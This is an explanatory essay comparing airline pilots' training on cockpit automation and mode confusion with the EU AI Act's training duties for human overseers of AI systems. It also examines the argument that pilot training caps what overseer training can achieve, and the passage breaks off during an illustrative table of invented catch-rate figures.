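# Airline pilot training as an upper bound on what training can do for AI oversight

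## Cockpit automation, mode confusion and how airline pilots are trained

Airline pilots steer by hand for only a small part of most flights. For the rest, they supervise a set of computers by giving them targets, watching what the aircraft does, and stepping in when something looks wrong. Aviation authorities have for decades set public rules on what pilots must study, practise and pass to do this job.

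Lawmakers now expect trained people to watch over AI systems and correct them when they fail. Pilots get far more training on their automation than any AI law requires of these overseers, yet crews have still misread it, sometimes fatally. Some conclude that AI overseers with less training cannot be expected to do better. Others answer that the pilots' record shows training works, or that cockpits and AI systems are too different to compare. Judging between these views requires knowing what cockpit automation does, how people misread it, and what pilots learn about it before they carry passengers.

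### Autopilot, autothrottle and flight director

The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold an altitude, turn to a heading, follow a route or fly down a radio beam to a runway. The autothrottle (Airbus calls its version autothrust) adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed or level of power. The flight director computes the same pitch and bank guidance that an autopilot would use, but only displays it for a pilot flying by hand to follow. The guidance appears as a pair of bars, or a similar symbol, on the primary flight display, the screen in front of each pilot that also shows attitude, speed and altitude.

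A crew can usually combine these systems freely. A pilot may fly by hand while the autothrottle controls the speed, or leave the autopilot on and move the thrust levers manually. So "the automation is on" seldom fully describes who or what is controlling the aircraft.

Pilots enter short-term instructions on a panel below the windscreen, which has knobs for speed, heading and altitude and buttons for choosing how the aircraft reaches them. They enter longer plans into the flight management system, a computer that holds the route and can guide the aircraft along it from takeoff through landing. Automation has large benefits. It has reduced the errors that tired pilots make and made navigation more precise and consistent, and nobody in the debate proposes removing it.

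### What a mode is, and how it changes

A mode is a setting that determines the automation's target and which control it uses to reach it. In one descent mode, for example, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the vertical speed the pilot has set, while the autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold the airspeed. In another, the engines go to idle and the autopilot uses the nose to hold the airspeed, so the rate of descent is whatever results. For a while, the two modes can look much alike from the pilot's seat.

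Modern airliners have many such settings. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report written for NASA at Ohio State University, counts at least five ways to change altitude in a cockpit with a flight management system. Manufacturers present this choice as a benefit because pilots can pick the method that suits the situation, but pilots also have to know what each mode does, when to use it, how to switch to another, and which one is active.

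Some mode changes follow directly from a pilot's command, but the automation makes others on its own. If a pilot selects a climb to 10,000 feet, the automation leaves its climb mode as the aircraft nears that height, enters a mode that levels the aircraft off, and then holds the altitude, without further input from the pilot. Pilots want and rely on this behavior. The automation can also change mode to keep a pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe condition. The same knob or button may have different effects depending on what the automation is doing at the time.

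The 1990 crash of an airliner near Bangalore shows how that last property can cause trouble. Sarter and Woods describe three ways into the aircraft's "open descent" mode, in which the engines go to idle and the automation disregards altitude limits programmed earlier. A pilot could select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, pull the speed knob while a mode called "expedite" was active, or select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one and levelling off. According to Sarter and Woods, the Bangalore pilot entered the mode the third way without knowing it. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods inferred what the pilot believed, but the design did make this mistake possible.

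The cockpit shows which modes are in use. Lamps on the control panel light up beside the selected buttons, and short text labels appear in green or white on the primary flight display (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Pilots call the strip of labels the flight mode annunciator. It typically has one column for the thrust mode and others for the vertical and lateral modes, and it distinguishes active modes from armed ones, which are ready to take over when some condition is met. A box usually appears around a new label for a few seconds.

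Each mode label is a few letters of text on a busy screen. Early systems had few modes, so one spot on the panel could show the whole status. Sarter and Woods found that later designs had spread it over several displays and left the pilot to put the pieces together. The labels do not change for long stretches of a flight, so pilots do not watch them constantly. A skilled pilot predicts when a change is due and looks at the right label then. During an approach, several modes may change within a short time, and the crew has to track them on top of its other work.

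### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Before "mode error" became an aviation problem, psychologists had studied it mostly in devices such as word processors, where a user types a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. These devices do nothing until someone acts, so the error is always an action the user took.

Sarter and Woods argued that this picture no longer fitted the cockpit. An aircraft's automation can carry out long sequences by itself and change mode without a fresh instruction, so a pilot can now go wrong by failing to step in. Pilots therefore need what Sarter and Woods named mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate the automation's behaviour. Earl Wiener, an earlier researcher in the field, liked to say that pilots on highly automated flight decks most often ask what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter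 and Woods proposed adding a question to this well-known list, and later used it as the title of the journal article that set out their argument, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*

*Mode confusion* is a mistaken belief about which mode an automated system is in or what that mode will do. An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected.

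A feature that Sarter and Woods criticised is a simple example of both. On one type of airliner, the pilot sets a descent in a single window, either as a vertical speed in feet per minute or as a flight path angle in degrees. The display's mode determines how the computers interpret the entry, and a vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same in the window as an angle of 2.5 degrees. Suppose a pilot approaching an airport at a ground speed of 150 knots wants a 2.5-degree descent, which is about 660 feet per minute, but the window is in vertical speed mode. The automation will descend at 2,500 feet per minute instead. From 3,000 feet above the ground, the aircraft would reach the surface in 72 seconds rather than the four and a half minutes the pilot expected.

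The mode confusion here is the pilot's mistaken belief that the window is set to degrees. It begins before anything has visibly gone wrong, and a glance at the mode label would correct it without harm. The automation surprise comes when the nose drops further than the pilot expected. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A fault can disconnect the autopilot and surprise a crew who understood its mode correctly, and a crew can be wrong about a mode for a whole flight without it ever mattering.

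Sarter and Woods saw pilots enter a new target without activating any mode that would act on it, and then wonder why the aircraft flew on as before. This is an everyday example of the other half of the definition, automation that fails to do something. They compared it to talking with a human colleague, who understands when told a new altitude that he is supposed to go there.

Their evidence came from descriptions of surprises that experienced airline pilots had met in service, observation of pilots converting from older aircraft, and a simulated flight with twenty airline pilots. They identified two sources of trouble. Pilots had gaps or errors in their mental model of how the modes behave and interact, and the displays made it laborious to see what the automation was doing. A NASA paper, *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, divides the problem slightly differently, into misidentifying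 the current mode, failing to understand its behaviour, and failing to predict it.

The division matters for the question of what training can do, because a course can correct a faulty mental model but can at most teach people to work around a bad display. If a trained crew misreads an opaque label, the label is part of the cause, so the limits of training don't explain the whole failure.

Sarter and Woods did not think more of the same instruction would correct the mental models either. They worried about "inert knowledge", which a pilot can recite in a classroom but fail to use in flight. They also noted that well-engineered automation works in nearly all routine situations, so the knowledge that matters is about rare ones, and people get few chances to practise it in ordinary work. Any trainer of supervisors will face this problem. They recommended training in realistic contexts and in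 the control of attention, together with fewer modes and better displays.

The Air Transport Association, the trade body of the American carriers, called for near-term action by airlines or their pilots to prevent common mode errors, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

### From first licence to airline service

The traditional route into an airline cockpit begins with a private pilot's licence. *Pilot training review* (Fletcher, 2017), a literature review for the British Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes the steps that follow. The trainee builds up flying hours, studies theory in ground school, and takes advanced flight training in aircraft and simulators to earn a "frozen" airline transport pilot licence. After training on a specific aircraft type, the holder may work as a first officer, the second pilot in the crew. The licence "unfreezes" once the pilot has flown the required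 number of hours. A full-time integrated course takes 16 to 20 months, including type training, while a modular course lets the trainee earn the same qualifications over a longer period and from different schools.

In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization introduced the multi-crew pilot licence as an alternative. It prepares trainees from the start for a particular airline and aircraft type. They learn the airline's own procedures early and must meet stated performance criteria to progress.

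Early training mostly teaches pilots to fly by hand. According to Fletcher, they become skilled with automation while earning the type rating, a qualification required for each aircraft type before a pilot can fly it for an airline. The course consists of a technical ground school, simulator sessions and a set of landings in the real aircraft, and it teaches trainees to use the flight management system and the airline's standard procedures. An experienced pilot who changes type takes a reduced version. How much is cut depends on the two aircraft, which usually share a design philosophy if they come from the same manufacturer.

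eCFR's *Subpart N—Training Program*, the US government's online text of the airline training rules that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces, sets numerical requirements for much of this as of July 2026. A pilot who is new to airline jets must have at least 120 hours of initial ground training, or 110 for a pilot who has completed a separate preparatory course for the airline transport certificate, plus two hours on stalls and upsets (an upset is an unintended and dangerous attitude or speed). As the rule is worded, the 120 hours include 40 hours of "basic indoctrination" in duties, regulations and the company's manual, which leaves roughly 80 for everything else, from weather and emergency drills to crew cooperation and the aircraft itself.

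Flight training requires at least 20 hours in the air for a captain and 10 for a first officer. These minimums do not apply if the airline uses an approved course in a full flight simulator, but the pilot must then practise every listed manoeuvre that a simulator can reproduce and pass a proficiency check at the standard required for the position he or she will hold. Without such a course, a pilot can still be excused from completing the set hours if he or she progresses well, has an instructor's recommendation and passes the flight check. The FAA withdraws this second exemption from any training base where pilots failed 20 per cent of these checks in the previous six months.

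The American system combines minimum time with demonstrated proficiency, and in flight training proficiency usually takes precedence. The FAA must approve each programme and can reduce the hours further if an airline justifies it. eCFR's Subpart N lists subjects but sets no minimum hours for "transition" training, which a pilot who has served on one jet takes when moving to the same seat in another.

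European rules also tie training to the aircraft type and the operator. A pilot who needs a new type rating or joins a new airline must complete the operator's conversion course before unsupervised line flying (ordinary flights with passengers or cargo). The course must cover the equipment installed on the aircraft that is relevant to the pilot's role.

Pilots then fly real flights under supervision. The FAA's 1995 final rule on this stage, reproduced on GovInfo, requires new captains and first officers to complete at least four operating cycles, each a full flight from takeoff to landing, and to fly at least two of them personally. It also requires 100 hours of line flying within 120 days of the qualifying test, so that pilots consolidate what they have learned before they forget it.

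### Recurrent training and checks

Airline pilots are trained and tested throughout their careers. In the United States, each round of recurrent ground training for jet pilots lasts at least 24 hours, plus another 30 minutes on stalls and upsets, and includes a quiz or other review of the pilot's knowledge. Recurrent flight training has no minimum hours, and pilots may pass a proficiency check instead.

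American airline captains are checked often. Under the 2019 text of the rule in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, a captain must have passed a proficiency check on the aircraft type within the past twelve months and, within the past six, either another check or an approved simulator course. The simulator course gives at least four hours at the controls, with a briefing before and after. It may consist of set manoeuvres, or of a session in which a full crew flies two typical flights and deals with abnormal events as they arise. A captain also needs a line check every twelve months, in which a check pilot qualified on the route and the aircraft observes at least one flight over a typical part of the network, according to *14 C.F.R. § 121.440 Line checks*. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* also requires every pilot to have made takeoffs and landings within the preceding 90 days.

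Airlines must analyse individual results to find pilots who perform poorly in training or fail several checks, and must give those pilots remedial training and follow their progress.

In Europe, an operator proficiency check is valid for six calendar months and covers normal, abnormal and emergency procedures, according to CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, the version of the European Union's rule that Britain kept in its own law. CAA's *ORO.FC.130 Recurrent training and checking* requires flight and ground training every year on the type of aircraft the pilot flies. Both rules apply to every member of the flight crew, including first officers. The airline decides much of the content.

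European airlines may also use evidence-based training, which starts from the problems crews meet in operation and assesses broad competencies as well as set manoeuvres. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the training topics by aircraft generation, but its *AMC7 ORO.FC232 EBT programme assessment and training topics* (2021) has no list for the oldest jets because few still fly and suitable simulators are lacking. Fletcher links the wider shift towards competencies to the complexity of modern cockpits, for which nobody can rehearse every possible event. The same review found little published evaluation of how effective the courses are over a pilot's career.

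### How much of it concerns automation

Subpart N sets no hours aside for the autopilot, the autothrottle or their modes. The ground syllabus requires instruction in the aircraft's major systems, gives flight controls, electrics and hydraulics as examples, and adds other systems "as appropriate". Automation therefore takes up an unstated share of the roughly 80 hours that remain after indoctrination. Pilots also use it in the simulator while they practise other things.

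The rules are more specific about flying without automation. Every 24 months, an American airline pilot must use an advanced simulator to practise manually flying at slow speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through an instrument departure and arrival. The pilot must also practise recovering from upsets and full stalls at the same interval, and from a bounced landing every 36 months. These exercises prepare pilots for when the automation disconnects or has to be switched off. It is less clear that they prepare pilots for automation that is working normally but in a mode they did not expect.

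Some pilots doubt that the courses teach enough about the systems. In *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, Petitt, an Airbus A330 pilot with 28 years in airlines and long experience as an instructor, argues that airlines have shortened their courses, moved the study of systems from the classroom to the pilot's home, and let trainees perform many procedures only once. She links the shortening to the Advanced Qualification Program, an American alternative to traditional training that lets an airline design its own course around proficiency objectives. When she asked 38 fellow A330 pilots, 35 said they had never felt less prepared for a first check on any other aircraft. This informal poll did not measure how well they flew, but it suggests that pilots can pass a check without confidently understanding the automation. Researchers have since examined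 that possibility in simulator experiments.

The amounts below are regulatory minimums for jet pilots, but approved programmes may require fewer hours than the American figures. The European column is based on Fletcher's account and the rule texts that Britain retained.

| Stage | United States (FAA) | Europe (EASA) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ground training | 120 hours (110 after the preparatory course), plus 2 on stalls and upsets | Technical ground school; operator conversion course |
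| Initial flight training | 20 hours for captains, 10 for first officers, or an approved simulator course and a check | Simulator sessions and landings in the aircraft |
| Early line flying | 4 flights, then 100 hours within 120 days of the test | Operator conversion course must come before unsupervised flights |
| Recurrent ground training | 24.5 hours a round | Every year |
| Proficiency checks | Captains: every 12 months, plus a second check or simulator course within 6 | All pilots: every 6 months |
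| Line check | Captains: every 12 months | Periodic checks |
| Stall and upset practice | Every 24 months | Within the operator's recurrent programme |
| Hours reserved for automation | None | None in the conversion rule, which requires training on installed equipment |

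## What AI law requires overseers to learn

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, is the nearest thing AI overseers have to the pilots' rulebook. It places training duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them in their work. A hospital that buys software to help read scans is a deployer, and a doctor it assigns to check the software's findings is an overseer.

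Article 4 requires every provider and deployer to take some action on training, whatever the system. Articles 14 and 26 require more, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and neither article applies yet.

### Article 4 as adopted in 2024

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, compares the original duty with the current one. The original duty, which applied from 2 February 2025, required providers and deployers to act "to their best extent" to give their staff, and anyone else who operated or used AI for them, a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. They had to consider what those people already knew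 and the context in which they would use the system.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, declined to define "sufficient". According to Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, the Commission held that the right level depended on context, so it would impose no strict requirements and planned no guidance for particular sectors. It did expect organisations to cover contractors as well as employees, and to teach people who only used generative AI about risks such as hallucination, in which a system produces fluent but false output. It also advised that asking staff only to read a system's instructions for use would be inadequate in many cases.

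Even in its stronger form, Article 4 set a goal but no way to measure whether it had been met, so a deployer in 2025 had to judge for itself whether its staff knew enough. An airline, by contrast, can tell whether a captain has met the standard because an examiner has watched the captain fly.

### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the mandatory duty altogether, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to such a change, and they kept the duty binding but weakened it. A provisional agreement in May 2026 already included the weaker wording, which Interface described as a concession to smaller firms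 that considered a uniform standard disproportionate. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June.

The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. They must still take account of people's knowledge and experience, the context of use, and the people on whom they use the system. But under a new sentence, they do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

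Before the amendment, an authority could ask whether a deployer had done its best to bring its overseers to a sufficient level of understanding. Now the deployer can comply by taking suitable measures, even if some overseers still don't understand the system. Token measures may still fall short, since the measures have to fit the people and the context. Interface reads the new text as requiring organisations to have a reasoned basis for the measures they choose. KI-Campus, a German online learning platform, welcomed the outcome in *EU AI Act* (2026) as a pragmatic adjustment that saved the article from removal.

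The European Parliament and Council gave two reasons in the preamble. Stakeholders had reported that stringent obligations did not suit every type of organisation, and data indicated that the obligations added to the compliance burden, especially for smaller enterprises. Neither reason concerns how much an overseer needs to know to catch a system's mistakes.

The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The recommendations could in time give employers a shared idea of good training, but they are meant to support the Commission and the member states and do not bind employers.

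### What a regulator does not ask for

*AI literacy*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, applies the new Article 4 and is unusually clear about the article's limits. An organisation does not have to use a standard course or a particular format, obtain a certificate, or appoint an AI officer. Supervisory authorities do not regularly check its training in advance. The organisation decides what the training contains, and it can range from self-study to a multi-stage advanced programme.

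In an outline it calls non-binding, the regulator suggests that staff first learn the basics of data and AI, then the technical features and risks of the systems their organisation uses, and finally train for their own role. Overseers would presumably need the role-specific stage most.

It also recommends that organisations record what they taught, to whom and for how long, evaluate whether the training met its aims, and offer refreshers when systems or their uses change. The records have a legal purpose. Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care if it leads to harm. This gives employers a reason beyond Article 4 to train people well, though the pressure comes mainly after something has gone wrong.

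National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission. The 2026 regulation also gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of some systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It lets the office fine the companies behind these systems for breaking any provision of the Act that applies to them.

### The stricter duties for high-risk systems

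A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Recruitment screening and creditworthiness assessment are examples of high-risk uses. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk when the product needs an independent assessment.

Article 14 is mainly a design rule. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with suitable interface tools. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

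- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 14's list reads much like a syllabus for supervising a cockpit, and its first item comes close to what Sarter and Woods called mode awareness. But Article 14 does not oblige anyone to teach it. A provider has to enable an overseer to understand the system and intervene, through the interface and the information it supplies, and the overseer may still fail to do either. The item on automation bias covers only awareness of the tendency. Researchers have begun to test in trials whether such awareness makes people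 check more carefully.

Article 26(2), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2026 amendment left this sentence unchanged, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Authority and support matter as much as training, since an overseer who spots an error but has no time to examine it, or cannot overrule the system, will not correct much.

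Article 26(2) requires more than Article 4 because it concerns the individual assigned to oversight. A deployer that offers a course still does not comply if the person it assigns lacks the necessary competence. The Act does not define that competence or prescribe a way to show it. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

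The most demanding rule applies to remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers may waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Airliners have two pilots for a similar reason, so that each can catch what the other misses.

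### When the stricter duties begin

The European Parliament and Council postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, the second of which contains Article 14 and the third Article 26. Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. The lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Article 4, which is in a different chapter, was not postponed.

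Interface observed during the negotiations that organisations deploying high-risk systems were still obliged to train the staff who operate them. Article 26(2) does contain this obligation, but as of October 2026 it does not yet apply to anyone. For now, a person who reviews an AI system's credit decisions has the same claim to training under the Act as a colleague who drafts emails with a chatbot, except that the employer must consider the context in which each uses AI.

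Many systems will remain exempt from the stricter duties for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when these duties begin to apply, they will cover it only after a significant change to its design. The provider may keep selling new units of the unchanged system. A company could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 and have no obligations to its overseers under Article 26(2), provided that the same version first went on sale before December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

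Some industries have their own rules. Under the 2026 regulation, Articles 14 and 26 no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26. Civil aviation was already separate. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules, but the Act itself will not set how pilots train for AI in the cockpit.

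### Outside the European Union

Interface describes the EU as the first jurisdiction with a binding, economy-wide AI literacy duty. Elsewhere it found national programmes, workforce schemes and sector-specific training requirements. The closest American counterpart in its comparison is the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under this voluntary framework, personnel, who would include overseers, should receive risk training relevant to their duties. A 2025 executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships but does not require employers to take part.

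Britain, unlike the EU, offers a credential. Workers who complete short courses on a government platform earn a digital badge that any employer can recognise, and the government aims to train 10 million people by 2030. The courses follow a public benchmark for general AI skills, so the badge is not evidence that its holder can supervise a particular system. China has concentrated on schools and requires AI instruction at primary and secondary level.

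### The duties beside the pilots' requirements

The table compares the legal minimums for airline pilots with those for AI overseers in the EU.

| Item | Airline pilots | Article 4 (in force) | Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Minimums for ground training; set flight hours or proven proficiency | None | None |
| Content | Listed subjects and manoeuvres, plus training on the aircraft type | The organisation decides, in light of staff and context | "Necessary" training; the system must let overseers understand, interpret, override and stop it |
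| Test | Proficiency checks | None | None, though the overseer must be competent |
| Renewal | Regular training and checks throughout a career | No interval | No interval |
| Loss of permission to operate | A pilot whose check has lapsed may not fly for the airline | Overseers need no individual permission | Overseers need no individual permission; the deployer must suspend a system that it has reason to think presents a risk |

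Pilot training rules don't set aside hours for automation, so the lack of required training hours in AI law matters less. Article 14 also explicitly names automation bias, which the American pilot syllabus does not.

The two regimes differ more in testing, because an AI overseer never has to show an examiner that he or she can do the job. A pilot who fails must retrain before flying again, whereas the AI Act's penalties fall on organisations. A hospital could break Article 26(2) by assigning an incompetent overseer, but there would be no overseer's licence to withdraw.

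Interface has proposed something closer to the pilots' system, a modest type rating with a recurrent check. People who oversee high-risk AI would need deep knowledge of the particular system, including how to recognise malfunction and when to intervene. Their employer would document an assessment of their competence and review it at least once a year or whenever the system changed. But Interface advises against certificates for now because nobody has a validated test to base them on. It cites a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the validated AI literacy scales were designed for students and the general public.

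Employers can exceed all of these minimums. Many overseers also have long professional training. A radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a scan has spent years learning to read scans without it, much as a pilot learns to fly by hand before learning the automation. The AI Act's training rules are far less demanding than those for pilots, but that comparison covers only what people must learn about the automated system and how they must show they have learned it, not what they know about the work itself.

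## The case that pilot training sets a ceiling for AI training

Some airline pilots have misunderstood what their automation was doing despite years of training and checks. People who doubt that training can make AI oversight reliable therefore question how much an afternoon's course could achieve.

The ceiling argument is about catch rates, the share of an automated system's failures that people notice and correct in time. It holds that if extensive pilot training leaves some failures uncaught, lighter training of AI overseers will leave at least as large a share uncaught. Most of the reasons for believing this come from psychologists who studied control rooms and cockpits. Lawyers and social scientists also worry that laws which rely on human oversight may do harm.

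### Why trained people still miss failures

Much of the reasoning comes from *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants where operators monitor automated processes, and took some examples from flight decks. She observed that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible, which leaves operators with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. That usually includes dealing with the automation's failures.

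To take over from a failing system, an operator needs the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to diagnose the fault. Both fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, but someone who has mostly watched the automation may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must step in suddenly lacks that up-to-date picture and has to act on very little information.

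The failure is also hard to notice. Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, held that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but she remarked that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

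Her most serious objection is that a person may not be able to check the computer's decisions. A company often automates a decision because a computer makes it faster or better than a person can, then asks a person to confirm that the computer is deciding correctly. The person cannot follow the computer's reasoning at its speed and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check it. Training does little about this, because the overseer's problem is not a lack of instruction. The objection is weaker where checking is much easier than deciding, as when an overseer looks up whether a court case cited by a chatbot exists.

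Bainbridge thought training could help with the rest. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. But she warned that operators would barely understand classroom theory without practical exercises and would soon forget it, and that no instructor can simulate a fault nobody has thought of. Instructors can therefore teach only general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

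Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely practise stepping in. This supports the ceiling argument's pessimism about short courses, but Bainbridge meant it as a case for spending more on training. Her paper is a short review of other people's research and contains no estimate of how many failures trained operators catch.

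Some lawyers make a similar claim about expertise. The University of Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, which describes a research project led by the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, warns that the risk grows where people regularly make many similar decisions, and that expert knowledge and experience do not protect them. If that is right, a radiologist's long medical education alone would not stop her from accepting a wrong AI finding. But experience in a job is not the same as practice in catching a machine's errors, so training aimed at those errors could still help.

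### From pilots to AI overseers

Bainbridge explained why a ceiling might exist but did not compare occupations by how much training they receive. Researchers on partly automated cars have come closer to such a comparison. Some point out that highly trained pilots can need minutes to work out what has gone wrong, and usually have that long at a high cruising altitude, whereas poorly trained drivers may have a fraction of a second. Others draw similar parallels between cockpits and cars but conclude that drivers should get more instruction.

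The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, extended her analysis from aviation and nuclear power to self-driving cars and then to AI systems generally. She argued that people are bad at taking over at the last moment in an emergency, and that designers keep giving them this role. But her subject is who gets blamed afterwards, and she did not argue that pilot training limits what training can achieve for AI overseers.

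*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the law on AI overseers directly, but mentions aviation only as a setting in which researchers have documented automation bias. The full argument is therefore a reconstruction from several sources. The mechanism comes from Bainbridge, the evidence that trained pilots miss things comes from the accident record, and the application to AI comes from critics of oversight law. These writers don't compare how much training pilots and AI overseers receive, which is the step that connects the parts.

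### The argument written out

Let *F(P)* be the catch rate of airline pilots with full pilot training, *P*. Let *A(t)* be the catch rate of people overseeing an AI system after an amount of training *t*, and let *L* be the light training they actually get. The argument needs four premises:

- More training never lowers the catch rate.
- The overseers' training is of no better quality than the pilots', so that *L* really is the smaller amount.
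- The AI system's failures are like those of cockpit automation, or harder to catch.
- Other safeguards, such as alarms, a second person who checks and time to think, are no stronger for the overseer than for the pilot.

The premises about training give *A(L)* ≤ *A(P)*: overseers with light training catch no more than the same overseers would with pilot-grade training. The premises about failures and safeguards give *A(P)* ≤ *F(P)*: with equal training, overseers catch no more than pilots do. Since pilots do not catch everything,

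*A(L)* ≤ *A(P)* ≤ *F(P)* < 100%.

The reasoning is valid, and one case in which trained pilots missed a failure is enough to establish the last inequality. The most relevant cases are the crashes of Air France 447 and Asiana 214. But accidents alone cannot show how far the pilots' rate is below 100 per cent, because calculating it also requires the number of failures that crews caught. The ceiling seriously constrains AI oversight if pilots catch 70 per cent of failures, but hardly matters if they catch 99.99 per cent.

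More training can do harm. A course that mostly shows a system working well could teach people to trust it too much. Bainbridge's remark about following instructions suggests that a heavily drilled operator may also keep applying a procedure that does not fit. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a critique of the research tradition that followed Bainbridge, objects that the field treats variation in how people perform as a liability to remove or control, even though few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. On this view, training that makes everyone respond alike could leave an organisation without the improvisation that catches an unfamiliar failure.

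The catch rate also does not measure how often overseers reject correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may cause overcorrection, in which people discount an AI system's output too heavily. An overseer who rejected every output would stop every failure but be useless. Training could therefore raise the catch rate and still make decisions worse, harming the organisation and people such as the loan applicants it wrongly turned down.

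The premise about quality is more doubtful than it looks. American rules reserve none of a pilot's training hours for automation modes, and much of the training goes into flying by hand, handling engine failures and other things that an AI overseer never needs. An overseer who spent ten hours finding planted errors in one AI system's output might get more relevant practice than many pilots get with their automation in a year. If so, the overseer's course has fewer total hours but does not provide less relevant practice, as the argument requires. Sarter and Woods's worry about inert knowledge also suggests that hours of instruction are a poor measure of usable skill.

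It is unclear whether AI systems fail in the ways autopilots do, and failures differ greatly even within one control room. Bainbridge considered a sudden breakdown relatively easy to identify, but pointed out that automatic control can hide a slower fault by compensating for its effects until it no longer can. A crew might catch nearly all sudden breakdowns but few slow faults. One overall catch rate for pilots would then be a poor guide to any particular kind of AI failure.

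Laux and Ruschemeier list many influences on automation bias besides training, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, interface design and whether people must account for their decisions. A lone reviewer with hundreds of cases to clear and nobody to consult has weaker protection than an airline crew, which makes the ceiling argument stronger. But a reviewer who can put a case aside until tomorrow, which a pilot in the air can't do with a decision, might exceed the pilots' catch rate with far less training.

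The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, shows how much can depend on the display. As Elish recounts, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Better training might have made them doubt that inference, but a gauge for the reactor's water level would have done so too. An accident like this shows the limit of what training achieved with that control panel, and changing the panel could raise the limit.

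### Three conclusions of different strength

People who cite the pilots' record may draw any of three conclusions from it, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The weakest claim is that training does not remove all failures. The accidents show this for pilots, and it would be surprising if AI overseers were an exception. Even this claim rules out treating a trained overseer as a complete safeguard.

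The ceiling argument leads to a stronger conclusion, that less training does no better than more. The argument depends on all four premises when it is used to compare AI overseers with pilots.

The strongest conclusion, that light training is worthless, does not follow even if every premise is true. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors and overseers with different amounts of training review them. The figures below are invented for illustration.

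| Training | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| Short course | 75 | 25 |
| Pilot-grade | 90 | 10 |

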